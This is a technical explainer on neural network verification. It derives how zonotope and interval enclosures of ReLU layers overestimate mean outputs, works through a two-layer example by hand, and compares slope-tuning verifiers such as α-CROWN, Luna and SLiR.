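The spread of x does depend on the number of inputs. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, write the density of such a sum as a convolution of rectangles, one for each input. The variance of x is a third of the sum of the squared coefficients. With d equal coefficients of r/d, the standard deviation is σ = r/√(3d). For a hundred inputs this is 0.058r, so the ends of the hull are more than 17 standard deviations from the centre.

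When c = 0, the enclosure's centre is r/4 for any number of inputs. With one input, the true mean is also r/4. With two, the density is triangular and the mean is r/6. With many, the density is close to Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the approximate mean.

### The Gaussian mean of ReLU

Let x be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Only positive values of x contribute to the mean of ReLU. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) substitutes x = μ + σz, which turns the mean into the integral of (μ + σz)φ(z) from z = -μ/σ upwards. The first term integrates to μΦ(μ/σ). The second integrates to σφ(μ/σ), because the derivative of -φ(z) is zφ(z). Therefore

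mean of ReLU = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) uses this formula to compute the exact mean output of a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Thompson and McCrory checked the result against random sampling on a network that predicts the health of lithium-ion cells. The difference shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as it should if the formula is exact. In deeper networks, the later pre-activations are not exactly Gaussian.

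At μ = 0 the formula reduces to σ/√(2π). Substituting σ = r/√(3d) gives

true mean ≈ r/√(6πd) ≈ 0.23r/√d.

Papers on enclosures do not seem to compare this value with the enclosure's centre, so the centre biases below are original calculations.

| Equal inputs d | Standard deviation | True mean | Enclosure's centre | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577r | 0.250r | 0.250r | 0 |
| 2 | 0.408r | 0.167r | 0.250r | 0.083r |
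| 3 | 0.333r | 0.135r | 0.250r | 0.115r |
| 10 | 0.183r | 0.073r | 0.250r | 0.177r |
| 100 | 0.058r | 0.023r | 0.250r | 0.227r |
| 784 | 0.021r | 0.008r | 0.250r | 0.242r |

The last row corresponds to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, for which the centre is about 30 times the true mean. The bias is not negligible even for the control tasks that Wendl and colleagues verify, which have only two to six state variables. With equal weights and centre 0, it is 0.08r for two inputs and 0.16r for six.

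The Gaussian formula is an approximation when the inputs are uniform. Banerjee and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Central Limit Theorems and Approximation Theory*, bound its error for any sum of independent terms with mean zero. For d equal uniform terms, their bound is of order r/d. The mean is of order r/√d, so the relative error goes to zero as d grows. The bound has an unspecified constant, so it cannot show how many inputs are enough, but exact calculation suggests that very few are. With two inputs, the formula gives 0.163r and the exact mean is 0.167r. With three, the formula gives 0.133r and the exact mean is 0.135r.

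### Unequal weights

Real neurons have unequal weights, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. At c = 0, symmetry makes the mean of ReLU half the mean of |x|, a quantity that mathematicians have studied closely. Chasapis, Gurushankar and Tkocz (2021), in *Sharp bounds on p-norms for sums of independent uniform random variables*, give the best possible constants for the mean of |x|^p when p is between 0 and 1. Letting p approach 1 gives

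0.230‖a‖ ≤ true mean ≤ 0.25‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + … + a_d². The two limits differ by less than 10%, so ‖a‖ almost determines the true mean.

Tang and Tkocz (2026), in *Szarek and Ball made simple*, describe what happens between the limits. They study sums of random vectors in three-dimensional space, each with a fixed length and a uniformly random direction. Any one coordinate of such a vector is uniform, by a theorem of Archimedes, so their result also applies to sums of uniform variables. If ‖a‖ stays fixed, making the coefficients more equal can only lower the mean, so the mean is highest for a single input and lowest in the limit of many equal inputs. Jakimiuk, Tang and Tkocz (2025), in *Khinchin inequalities for uniforms on spheres with a deficit*, confirm the lower limit by showing that the average length of the summed vector is at least 0.921‖a‖, its value in the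 Gaussian limit. The mean of ReLU is a quarter of that length, so it is at least 0.230‖a‖.

The enclosure's centre is a quarter of r, the sum of the absolute coefficients. The bias therefore depends on the ratio r/‖a‖, which is 1 when only one input has a nonzero coefficient and √d when all d coefficients have the same absolute value. The square of this ratio acts as an effective number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has a hundred inputs, one with coefficient 1 and the others with coefficient 0.01. Then r is 1.99 and ‖a‖ is about 1.005, so the effective number is only 3.9. The true mean is between 0.23 and 0.26, and the centre is 0.50, about twice as high.

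Weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, as is common before training, are much closer to equal. Their effective number of inputs is about 2d/π, or 64% of the actual number. With 784 inputs, the true mean is about 0.010r, compared with 0.008r for equal weights, and the bias is still 0.24r.

### Why the centre is never too low

In all of these examples, the enclosure's centre is at or above the true mean. This is true for any coefficients and any c, as long as the inputs are independent and uniform. The proof has three steps.

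1. **The density of x is symmetric about c and never rises as we move away from c.** This is clear for a single uniform term. Adding another term, uniform on [-a, a], replaces the density at each point by its average over a window of width 2a. As the window moves away from c, it loses points near c and gains points further away, so the average cannot rise.
2. **Such a distribution is a mixture of shorter uniform distributions, all centred on c.** To see this, cut the area under the density into thin horizontal strips. Each strip covers an interval [c - s, c + s] with s no greater than r.
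3. **Within the mixture, a wider uniform distribution never has a lower mean of ReLU.** If s ≤ |c|, the interval does not cross zero and the mean is ReLU(c). If s > |c|, the mean is (c + s)²/(4s), or c/2 + s/4 + c²/(4s), which increases with s. At s = r, it equals the enclosure's centre.

Averaging over the mixture gives

ReLU(c) ≤ true mean ≤ u²/(2(u - l)).

For an unstable neuron, the uniform distribution on [l, u] is the only symmetric, single-peaked distribution around c that reaches the upper limit. All others give a positive bias.

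The proof also limits the size of the bias. Subtracting ReLU(c) from the centre leaves u²/(2(u - l)) if c is negative and l²/(2(u - l)) if c is positive. In both cases,

0 ≤ centre bias ≤ min(|l|, u)²/(2(u - l)) = (r - |c|)²/(4r).

The upper limit is largest at c = 0, where it is r/4. It falls as the hull moves away from zero, reaching r/16 at c = r/2.

With many inputs of similar weight, the bias is close to this limit because x is usually close to c. For a hundred equal inputs with r = 1 and c = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a mean of 0.101. The centre is 0.3025, so the bias is 0.2015, compared with a limit of 0.2025. The neuron's bounds, [-0.9, 1.1], make it unstable, but its pre-activation is positive about 96% of the time. With 784 equal inputs, it would be positive in all but about one case in a million, but the enclosure step would still treat it as unstable and give it the same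 centre.

The chord slope is still the best choice here, because the centre of the tightest band is already too high and, as the previous section showed for fixed bounds, any other slope raises it further. The interval enclosure has slope 0, and its midpoint is r/2 when c = 0, so for many inputs its bias is about twice that of the zonotope.

Independence affects the size of the bias but not always its direction. If a change in lighting moves every pixel by the same random amount, x depends on a single uniform variable. If all the weights also have the same sign, x is uniform on the whole hull and the bias is zero. If the signs are mixed, the pixels' effects partly cancel, so x is uniform on a shorter interval around c and the centre is again too high.

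In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's centre can be too high but never too low. The output's centre can be off in either direction, because negative output weights reverse the sign of a neuron's error.

A simpler method underestimates the mean. Diamzon and Venturi replace each activation by its tangent at the value the neuron takes for the mean input. They use leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative values. For an ordinary ReLU, the same method gives ReLU(c), the lower limit above, which is the output at the centre of the input box. With a hundred equal inputs and c = 0, this estimate is too low by 0.023r, about a tenth of the error of the enclosure's centre, which is too high by 0.227r.

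### Other distributions with the same mean

If the inputs are not uniform, the distribution of x may have more than one peak, and the centre can then be too low. The error is still bounded if x stays in [l, u] and has mean c.

Jensen's inequality supplies the lower limit. It states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so the mean of ReLU is at least ReLU(c). For the upper limit, ReLU never rises above the chord λ*(x - l). Since c is the midpoint of [l, u], the chord's average is λ*(c - l) = u/2. Hence

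ReLU(c) ≤ true mean ≤ u/2.

The upper limit is the midpoint of the interval enclosure, so under these assumptions the midpoint never underestimates the mean. The midpoint equals the mean when x is l or u with equal probability. In that case, the zonotope's centre underestimates the mean by h, the largest amount possible.

When each input always takes one of the two endpoints of its range, the centre bias can change sign as the number of inputs grows. Suppose c = 0 and there are d terms, each equally likely to be -r/d or r/d, as when a random perturbation moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. With one input, the mean is r/2 and the centre bias is -r/4. With two or three inputs, the mean is r/4 and the bias is zero. With four, the mean is 3r/16 and the bias is r/16. With a hundred, the mean is 0.040r and the bias is 0.210r.

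The shape of the distribution explains the change. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* plots weighted sums of two-valued inputs with a little noise added. With two inputs the density has two peaks, but it approaches a bell curve as the number of inputs rises to ten. Two-valued inputs still give a mean at least as high as uniform ones with the same coefficients. Tang and Tkocz prove this for every convex function by applying the same chord argument to one input at a time.

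### The exact condition for preserving the mean

For any distribution of x on [l, u], let e(x) be the error ReLU(x) - (λ*x + h). The true mean is λ*E[x] + h + E[e(x)], and the enclosure's centre is λ*c + h. Subtracting one from the other gives

centre bias = λ*(c - E[x]) - E[e(x)].

Both terms are zero when x has mean c and the error averages to zero, the same two conditions as in the uniform case. If x has mean c, the output's mean matches the centre of the output zonotope only if the error averages to zero. If x has a different mean, the two terms may still cancel by accident. For example, if the bounds are [-1, 1] but x is always 0.25, the output is also 0.25, which is the centre of the output zonotope.

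The pair of two-valued inputs meets both conditions without being uniform. Their sum is -r, 0 or r with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The error is r/4 when the sum is -r or r, and -r/4 when it is 0, so it averages to zero.

When x has mean c, the condition simplifies, because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 and so the mean of ReLU(x) depends only on c and the average of |x|. The centre is unbiased exactly when the average of |x| equals its value for a uniform distribution on [l, u], which is (l² + u²)/(2(u - l)). At c = 0 this value is r/2, and a sum of many independent inputs is usually much closer to zero than that.

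The mean-preserving offset of Wendl and colleagues works for any distribution of x for which the mean of ReLU(x) is known, but it requires a much wider band when x is concentrated. For a hundred equal inputs with c = 0, the offset falls from 0.25r to 0.023r, and the band's half-height rises from 0.25r to 0.477r. The hull of the output grows from [-0.5r, r] to about [-0.95r, r], although the neuron's true range is [0, r].

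## A network with two ReLU layers, worked by hand

In the first layer, a neuron's bias depends only on the distribution of its own pre-activation. In later layers, neurons also inherit the errors of the layers before them. The following network is small enough to solve exactly, so each error can be traced to its source:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ - x₂)

output = ReLU(y - 1)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on [-1, 1]. The formula for y comes from the two-input network of Athavale and colleagues in the first section. There the inputs ranged over [0, 1] and only one hidden neuron was unstable, but here both hidden neurons are.

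### The first layer

Both pre-activations have bounds [-2, 2], so the chord slope and h are both 0.5. Since x₁ and x₂ already range over [-1, 1], they can serve as the zonotope's first two factors. With β₁ and β₂ for the error factors that the ReLU steps add, the two neurons are

0.5 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5β₁

0.5 + 0.5(x₁ - x₂) + 0.5β₂

and their sum is

y = 1 + x₁ + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂.

This zonotope has range [-1, 3] and centre 1. The input x₂ has cancelled. With intervals, we keep only each neuron's range, [0, 2], so x₂ cannot cancel, and y has range [0, 4] and centre 2.

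The exact value of y depends on how x₁ compares with |x₂|:

- If x₁ ≥ |x₂|, neither pre-activation is negative and y = 2x₁. This happens for a quarter of the inputs.
- If |x₁| < |x₂|, exactly one neuron is on and y = x₁ + |x₂|. This happens for half of the inputs.
- If x₁ ≤ -|x₂|, both neurons are off and y = 0. This happens for the remaining quarter.

The true range is therefore [0, 2]. Each neuron has two equal inputs and a hull of radius 2, so its mean is 2/6 = 1/3 by the result in the previous section, and the mean of y is 2/3.

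Neither enclosure contains the other. The zonotope includes impossible negative values, and the interval includes impossible values between 3 and 4. Their intersection is [0, 3]. The constrained zonotopes of Debbas and colleagues give the same range.

### The second layer

The zonotope bounds y - 1 by [-2, 2], so the slope and h are again 0.5. With a third error factor β₃, the output is

0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.5β₃

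with range [-1, 2] and centre 0.5. The interval method bounds y - 1 by [-1, 3], and the output by [0, 3].

To find the true mean, we integrate y - 1 over the inputs where it is positive. The density of (x₁, x₂) is 1/4 everywhere on the square.

**Both neurons on.** Here y - 1 = 2x₁ - 1, which is positive when x₁ > 1/2. For each x₁, the other input ranges from -x₁ to x₁, an interval of length 2x₁. The contribution is

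1/4 × ∫ 2x₁(2x₁ - 1) dx₁ from 1/2 to 1 = 5/48.

**One neuron on.** With v = |x₂|, y - 1 equals x₁ + v - 1. It is positive when x₁ lies between 1 - v and v, which requires v > 1/2. Integrating over x₁ gives (2v - 1)²/2. Since x₂ can be v or -v, the contribution is

1/4 × 2 × ∫ (2v - 1)²/2 dv from 1/2 to 1 = 2/48.

The true mean is therefore 7/48, or about 0.146.

| | Range of y | Centre or mean of y | Range of output | Centre or mean of output |
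|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | 0.667 | [0, 1] | 0.146 |
| Zonotope | [-1, 3] | 1 | [-1, 2] | 0.5 |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 2 | [0, 3] | 1.5 |

Both enclosures of the output are three times as wide as the true range, but the centre bias is 17/48 (about 0.354) for the zonotope and 65/48 (about 1.354) for the interval.

In this network, the zonotope's centre is 1/2, the midpoint of the true range [0, 1], so an enclosure with no excess width would have the same centre and the same bias. The output is 0 for 11/16 of the inputs, which pulls the mean far below the midpoint.

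### Error factors are functions of the input

As with the single neuron in the first section, the inputs determine the error factors. The formulas for the two neurons give the correct outputs only when

β₁ = |x₁ + x₂| - 1

β₂ = |x₁ - x₂| - 1.

The average of |x₁ + x₂| is 2/3, so β₁ and β₂ each have mean -1/3. Both enter y with coefficient 0.5, which is why the centre of y is 1/3 too high.

The two factors also depend on each other. For β₁ to equal 1, both inputs must be 1 or both must be -1. Then x₁ - x₂ is 0 and β₂ is -1. In general, |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ - x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so

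0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) - 1.

The total error is never positive, but the zonotope allows it to be as large as 1, so the zonotope's upper bound on y is 3 when the true maximum is 2. The formula also shows that x₂ still affects y through the error factors, even though it cancelled from the linear part.

*A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2011), which combines zonotopes with probabilities, treats the factors that come from inputs as independent. It treats the factors that nonlinear operations create as having an unknown dependence on the others.

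In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda apply this idea to a network with the same first layer. One of its outputs is the same function y, but x₁ is uniform on [-2, 2] and x₂ on [-1, 1]. They bound the probability that y is at least 2. The true probability is 1/4, because y reaches 2 only when x₁ ≥ 1 (apart from single points). With each input distribution described by 1,000 pieces, their probabilistic zonotope gives bounds of 0 and 0.751.

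More pieces would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the error factors. In this version, y = 1.5 + x₁ + 0.75β₁ + 0.75β₂. The probability that y reaches 2 would be 0 if both error factors were always -1, and 0.75 if both were always 1. Assuming that they are independent of x₁ and have mean zero gives 0.375, which is within these bounds but 1.5 times the true probability. When Goubault and colleagues split the input box into small pieces and propagate a separate zonotope from each, the bounds narrow to 0.25 and 0.251.

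Another approach is to track the dependence itself. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) propagate bounds on each neuron's distribution and on a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another. Their method covers both the dependence between inputs and the dependence the network creates. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and they have not yet implemented the method.

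### From the true mean to the centre

The zonotope's centre exceeds the true mean because the error factors are treated as independent and uniform, as in Wendl and colleagues' interpretation, and because the ReLU step uses only the zonotope's hull.

To measure the first effect, let t be the total error 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, so that y - 1 = x₁ + t. If t is independent of x₁, then averaging ReLU(x₁ + t) over x₁ gives (1 + t)²/4. Averaging this over t gives

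((1 + mean of t)² + variance of t)/4.

With independent uniform error factors, t has mean 0 and variance 1/6, so the mean output is 7/24, or about 0.292. By coincidence, this is exactly twice the true mean.

The second effect raises the value from 0.292 to 0.5. The centre of 0.5 would be correct if the pre-activation y - 1 were uniform on [-2, 2], but under the zonotope's own density it is a sum of three independent uniform terms with coefficients 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The same bias occurs in a neuron with several inputs, except that here two of the inputs are error factors.

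The same formula separates the first effect into smaller steps. Each row of the table changes one assumption about y - 1:

| Assumption | Mean output | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 7/48 | 0.146 |
| Total error has its true distribution but is independent of x₁ | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Each error factor has its true distribution, but all are independent | 5/36 | 0.139 |
| Error factors are uniform and independent | 7/24 | 0.292 |
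| y - 1 is uniform on its hull | 1/2 | 0.500 |

In this network, ignoring dependence lowers the mean output by 0.021 in one step and raises it by 0.014 in the next, for a net decrease of less than 0.01. These effects may not offset each other in other networks. Replacing the factors' true distributions with uniform ones has a larger effect, raising the mean output by 0.153. Of that increase, 10/11 comes from changing the mean of t from -1/3 to 0, and the rest comes from the larger variance.

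The result suggests that a wrong mean can matter more than a missing correlation. Correcting the average of each error factor would remove most of the effect of the wrong mean here, without modeling how the factors depend on one another.

### How a bias passes through later layers

For any input, a ReLU network's real output equals its zonotope formula evaluated at the right values of the factors. This gives an exact expression for the centre bias of an output. If the error factors have coefficients g₁, g₂, … in the final zonotope and the input factors have mean zero, then

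centre bias = -(g₁E[β₁] + g₂E[β₂] + …).

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so dependence between the factors matters only through its effect on the means of later error factors.

In the example, β₃ = |y - 1| - 1, which has mean -3/8. The bias is therefore

0.25 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 1/6 + 3/16 = 17/48.

The first layer contributes 1/6 and the second contributes 3/16. This division by layer differs from the division by assumption above, but the total is the same.

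An affine layer multiplies the biases of its inputs by its weights and adds the results, so a negative weight reverses the sign of the bias it multiplies. An unstable ReLU multiplies the incoming bias by its chord slope, which is less than 1, and adds a new bias. A stable ReLU leaves the incoming bias unchanged, or removes it if the neuron is always off. In the example, the first layer makes y too high by 1/3, and the second ReLU halves this to 1/6 and then adds 3/16.

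The new bias is positive when the error factor has a negative mean. The error factor is negative when the pre-activation lies between l/2 and u/2, and positive nearer the ends of the hull. As enclosures become looser, the hull extends further beyond the values the neuron actually takes, so these values tend to fall between l/2 and u/2, and h can also grow.

The verifier can tighten the second layer's bounds if it also stores the interval range of y. Intersecting that range with the zonotope's range gives [0, 3], which bounds y - 1 by [-1, 2] instead of [-2, 2]. The zonotope's centre before the ReLU is still 0, but the chord slope becomes 2/3 and h becomes 1/3, so the output's centre falls from 0.5 to 0.333.

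With the exact bounds, [-1, 1], the centre would fall to 0.25 and the bias to 5/48. The second ReLU's bias would then be -1/16, which offsets part of the 1/6 from the first layer. This second bias is negative because y is exactly 0 for a quarter of the inputs. That puts a spike of probability 1/4 at the lower end of the hull, where the error is largest and positive. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues treat such spikes separately because ReLU creates them whenever it maps a range of values to zero.

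Suppose the network subtracts its two hidden neurons instead of adding them. Each neuron's centre is too high by 1/6, so the biases cancel and the difference has the correct centre, 0. The zonotope's range, [-2, 2], is also exact. But applying ReLU to the difference adds a new bias, giving a centre of 0.5 when the true mean is 0.25.

In a wide layer, exact cancellation is unlikely. If a hundred neurons have the same bias b and the next layer gives them weights of 1 or -1 at random, the typical size of the resulting bias is 10b. If all the weights are 1, it is 100b. Training can make the signs far from random, so the size of the weights alone does not determine how much bias remains.

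A negative weight can also make the biases from successive layers partly cancel. Let z be the output of the original network, and add a third layer that computes ReLU(1 - z). Since z is always between 0 and 1, this ReLU leaves 1 - z unchanged, and the true mean is 41/48, or about 0.854. The zonotope for 1 - z has range [-1, 2] and centre 0.5, which is too low by 0.354. The zonotope approximation of the third ReLU raises the centre to 0.667, so the bias shrinks to -0.188. The centre of a deeper neuron can therefore be too low even when the inputs are independent and uniform, which cannot happen in the first layer.

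**Accumulation.** If the third layer instead applies ReLU to z itself, the biases add up. The true mean stays at 0.146, but each further ReLU raises the centre, as in the earlier example of a ReLU applied twice:

| Total ReLU layers | Range | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | [-1, 2] | 0.500 |
| 3 | [-0.667, 2] | 0.667 |
| 4 | [-0.5, 2] | 0.750 |
| 5 | [-0.4, 2] | 0.800 |

After k layers in total, the range is [-2/k, 2] and its centre is 1 - 1/k. With every layer, the enclosure narrows and its centre moves further from the mean, approaching 1. Storing each ReLU's interval range would stop this, as it did in that example.

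Discarding shared factors can also make bounds widen rapidly, even without ReLUs. Bouissou and colleagues tested a digital filter in which each output is a weighted sum of recent inputs and the two previous outputs. They measured the width of their probability bounds by summing the widths of the pieces, each weighted by its probability. After 10 steps, this measure was 1.2 with shared factors and 11,185 with a method that treated the dependence on earlier outputs as unknown. After 20 steps, it was 0.5 and about 18 million. Because the filter is linear, the difference comes entirely from the lost dependence.

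## Verifiers that tune the slopes

In the worked network, every unstable neuron used the chord slope, which minimizes the area of each neuron's band. Other slopes may still give a better bound on the network's output. Several verifiers therefore treat the slopes as parameters and search for the values that give the best output bound.

### The best slope depends on the bound

Take the sum from the worked network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ - x₂), with both inputs between -1 and 1, and give both neurons the same slope λ. Up to the chord slope of 0.5, each neuron's error half-height is 1 - λ, so the zonotope is

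y = 2(1 - λ) + 2λx₁ + (1 - λ)β₁ + (1 - λ)β₂

with range [-2λ, 4 - 2λ]. Beyond 0.5, the half-height is λ and the range is [-2λ, 6λ]. The true range is [0, 2] and the true mean is 2/3.

| Slope λ | Range of y | Centre | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 4] | 2 | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | [-0.5, 3.5] | 1.5 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 (chord) | [-1, 3] | 1 | 0.333 |
| 1 | [-2, 6] | 2 | 1.333 |

Of the slopes from 0 to 1, the verifier can prove that y is never negative only with slope 0. The chord slope gives the best upper bound, 3. The best slope for the same neurons therefore depends on which bound the verifier is computing.

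The range has width 4 for every slope λ from 0 to 0.5, because raising λ by 0.1 lengthens the x₁ term by 0.2 and shortens each error term by 0.1. Raising λ also moves the range down. Intersecting the ranges for slopes 0 and 0.5 gives [0, 3], as in the previous section.

### Separate lines above and below

A zonotope forces this choice because the two edges of its band are parallel. If the bottom edge is horizontal, the top edge must be horizontal too. DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods from 2019 and 2018, use separate lines:

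αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λ*(x - l)

The upper line is the chord, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the two methods as the same analysis.

The upper line is fixed because no other slope is useful. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an upper line is steeper than every edge of the function's upper convex hull, or shallower than every edge, some other upper line is at least as low everywhere and lower at almost every point. For ReLU, the upper hull has one edge, the chord. The lower hull has two edges, with slopes 0 and 1, so every lower slope between them can be useful. A zonotope with any slope other than the chord's therefore has a higher top edge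 than necessary.

The standard rule for α minimises the area between the two lines, which is

u(u - l)/2 - α(u² - l²)/2.

The area is linear in α, so it is always smallest at an end of the range. The rule picks slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. For bounds [-1, 3], it picks slope 1, which gives an area of 2, compared with 3 for the chord-slope band of a zonotope.

To bound the output, these methods work backwards from it. At each ReLU they substitute the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. For the upper bound on y, both coefficients are positive, so the method substitutes both chords:

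y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ - x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower bound, with the same α for both neurons,

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ - x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ -2α.

Both neurons have bounds [-2, 2], so slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas. The area rule, as stated by LeCates and Wu, then sets the slope to 1, which gives a range of [-2, 3], while slope 0 would have given [0, 3]. The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, without accounting for what the network does with the neuron's output.

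### The update loop

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the rule with a search. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, write out its loop, of which DeepPoly is the special case with no updates. For a lower bound, the steps are:

1. Compute bounds for every neuron by interval propagation and find the unstable neurons.
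2. Give each unstable neuron a starting slope, usually from the area rule.
3. Substitute backwards from the output to obtain a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the output.
4. Find the smallest value of this function on the input box. For a box of radius ε, it is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Call it L(α), where α is now the list of all slopes.
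5. Move the slopes a small step in the direction that raises L(α), then set any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

With step size η, step 5 is

α ← clip(α + η∇L(α), 0, 1).

For an upper bound, the loop lowers the largest value instead.

With one common slope α, the lower bound for y is L(α) = -2α, and its derivative is -2. Starting from α = 1 with step size η = 0.25, the slope goes to 0.5 and then 0, which raises the bound from -2 to -1 and then 0. The next step would take the slope to -0.5, but clipping returns it to 0.

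Each round produces a valid bound, whether or not the search has converged, because the line αx is at or below ReLU(x) everywhere for any α from 0 to 1. Without clipping, α could leave this range and make the bound unsound. For example, at slope -0.5, the line would equal 1 at x = -2, where ReLU is 0. The search problem is not convex, so the loop may stop at slopes that are not the best, but this only makes the bound looser. LeCates and Wu add that their guarantee holds only up to floating-point rounding, whereas DeepZ rounds outwards.

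Tuning a zonotope's slope is sound because the verifier recomputes the error half-height for each slope. The band therefore always covers the ReLU graph, even at slopes outside [0, 1].

The upper bound on an output can also depend on the lower lines. If the network subtracts its second neuron instead of adding it, the upper bound uses that neuron's lower line, giving

0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 - α(x₁ - x₂).

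Its largest value is exact, at 2, for any α up to 0.5, but rises to 3 at slope 1. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, therefore searches for the lower and upper bounds separately, each with its own slopes. A shared slope would do no harm in a network with one hidden layer and one output, because each neuron's lower line affects only one of the two bounds, but in deeper networks that line can affect both.

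Luna also tunes the slopes that determine the bounds l and u of later neurons. Its objective includes only the output, so an update can loosen some of these intermediate bounds. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest bound it has found for each neuron.

### What tuning gains

The clearest test for zonotopes comes from Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. They verify networks that apply one layer repeatedly until its values stop changing. Their enclosure, CH-Zonotope, is a zonotope plus a box. The ReLU step puts its new error into the box, and the method periodically merges generators to keep their number fixed. The default slope is the chord slope. (Their printed formula for the new centre omits the factor λ on the old centre. For bounds [-1, 3] it would give 1.375 instead of 1.125, and the band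 would miss ReLU's value at zero.)

They tried to certify 100 images of handwritten digits on a network with 87 hidden values, at a radius of 0.05:

| Enclosure | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 0 | 0.38 |
| CH-Zonotope, chord slope | 24 | 7.81 |
| CH-Zonotope, up to 60 tuning steps | 27 | 13.85 |
| CH-Zonotope, up to 200 tuning steps | 30 | 17.48 |

An attack changed the answer on all but 75 of the images, so at most 75 could be certified. Keeping shared factors produced most of the gain, and tuning the slopes certified six more images. Müller and colleagues tuned only for images that were already close to certification, so the average times understate how long tuning takes on an image that needs it.

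Kern and colleagues tested tuning on activation functions other than ReLU. Their method, called SLiR, chooses a slope m and then shifts the line up until it covers the function f:

offset = largest value of f(x) - mx on [l, u].

A matching downward shift gives the lower line. Any slope is therefore sound, and a new activation function needs no special derivation. For ReLU and a slope between 0 and 1, the offsets are 2H above and 0 below, the same as for a zonotope's band. When the largest value has no simple formula, SLiR encloses f between piecewise linear functions once, before tuning, and uses those instead.

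The main comparison used convolutional networks, with 100 images for each and 20 tuning steps for each output bound. These are the numbers of certified digit images, before and after tuning:

| Activation function | α-CROWN | SLiR | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 | 95 |

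On all four networks, SLiR certified more images before tuning than α-CROWN did after it, so the starting lines mattered more than the tuning. α-CROWN breaks Mish into many elementary functions and relaxes each one, and tuning recovered little of the precision this lost. On the GELU network, tuning raised α-CROWN's total time from 6.7 to 3,488 seconds. On a fully connected tanh network, where α-CROWN uses lines designed for tanh, tuning raised the number of images it certified from 10 to 20, and SLiR certified 21.

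*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the same shifting idea to functions of several variables, such as the equations of motion of a vehicle with a neural controller. It also computes the offsets from the slopes, which leaves the slopes free for tuning.

Two implementations can reach different bounds even with the same lines. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the standard implementation of α-CROWN, on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 verification competition. Both ran 20 rounds at the same initial learning rate. On a CPU, Luna's ranges were on average narrower for five sets, equal for four, and wider by at most 0.22% for two. The largest improvement was about 10%, on networks that approximate controllers. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 problems within 300 seconds, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a GPU, both finished all the problems, and Luna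 was usually two to three times faster.

A few problems can dominate these average widths. On one set, Luna's average was 0.16 over the 95 problems that both tools finished on a CPU, but 12.78 over all 100 on a GPU. The other five problems must account for nearly all of the higher average.

Tuning the slopes also cannot restore dependence between inputs that the description of the inputs discarded. Le and colleagues bound the error of a neural decoder for images sent by radio, where one unknown rotation affects every received symbol. At the largest rotation they tested, they certified 19 cases using a separate interval for each symbol, and 192 using two shared variables to describe the rotation, on the same kind of trained network.

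### What the leading tools do now

The annual verification competition ranks complete tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen entries. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. CORA, a zonotope-based tool from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed.

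α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes for both intermediate and final bounds. It also uses branch and bound, cutting planes (extra linear constraints), and exact integer programming on smaller networks, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of tuning.

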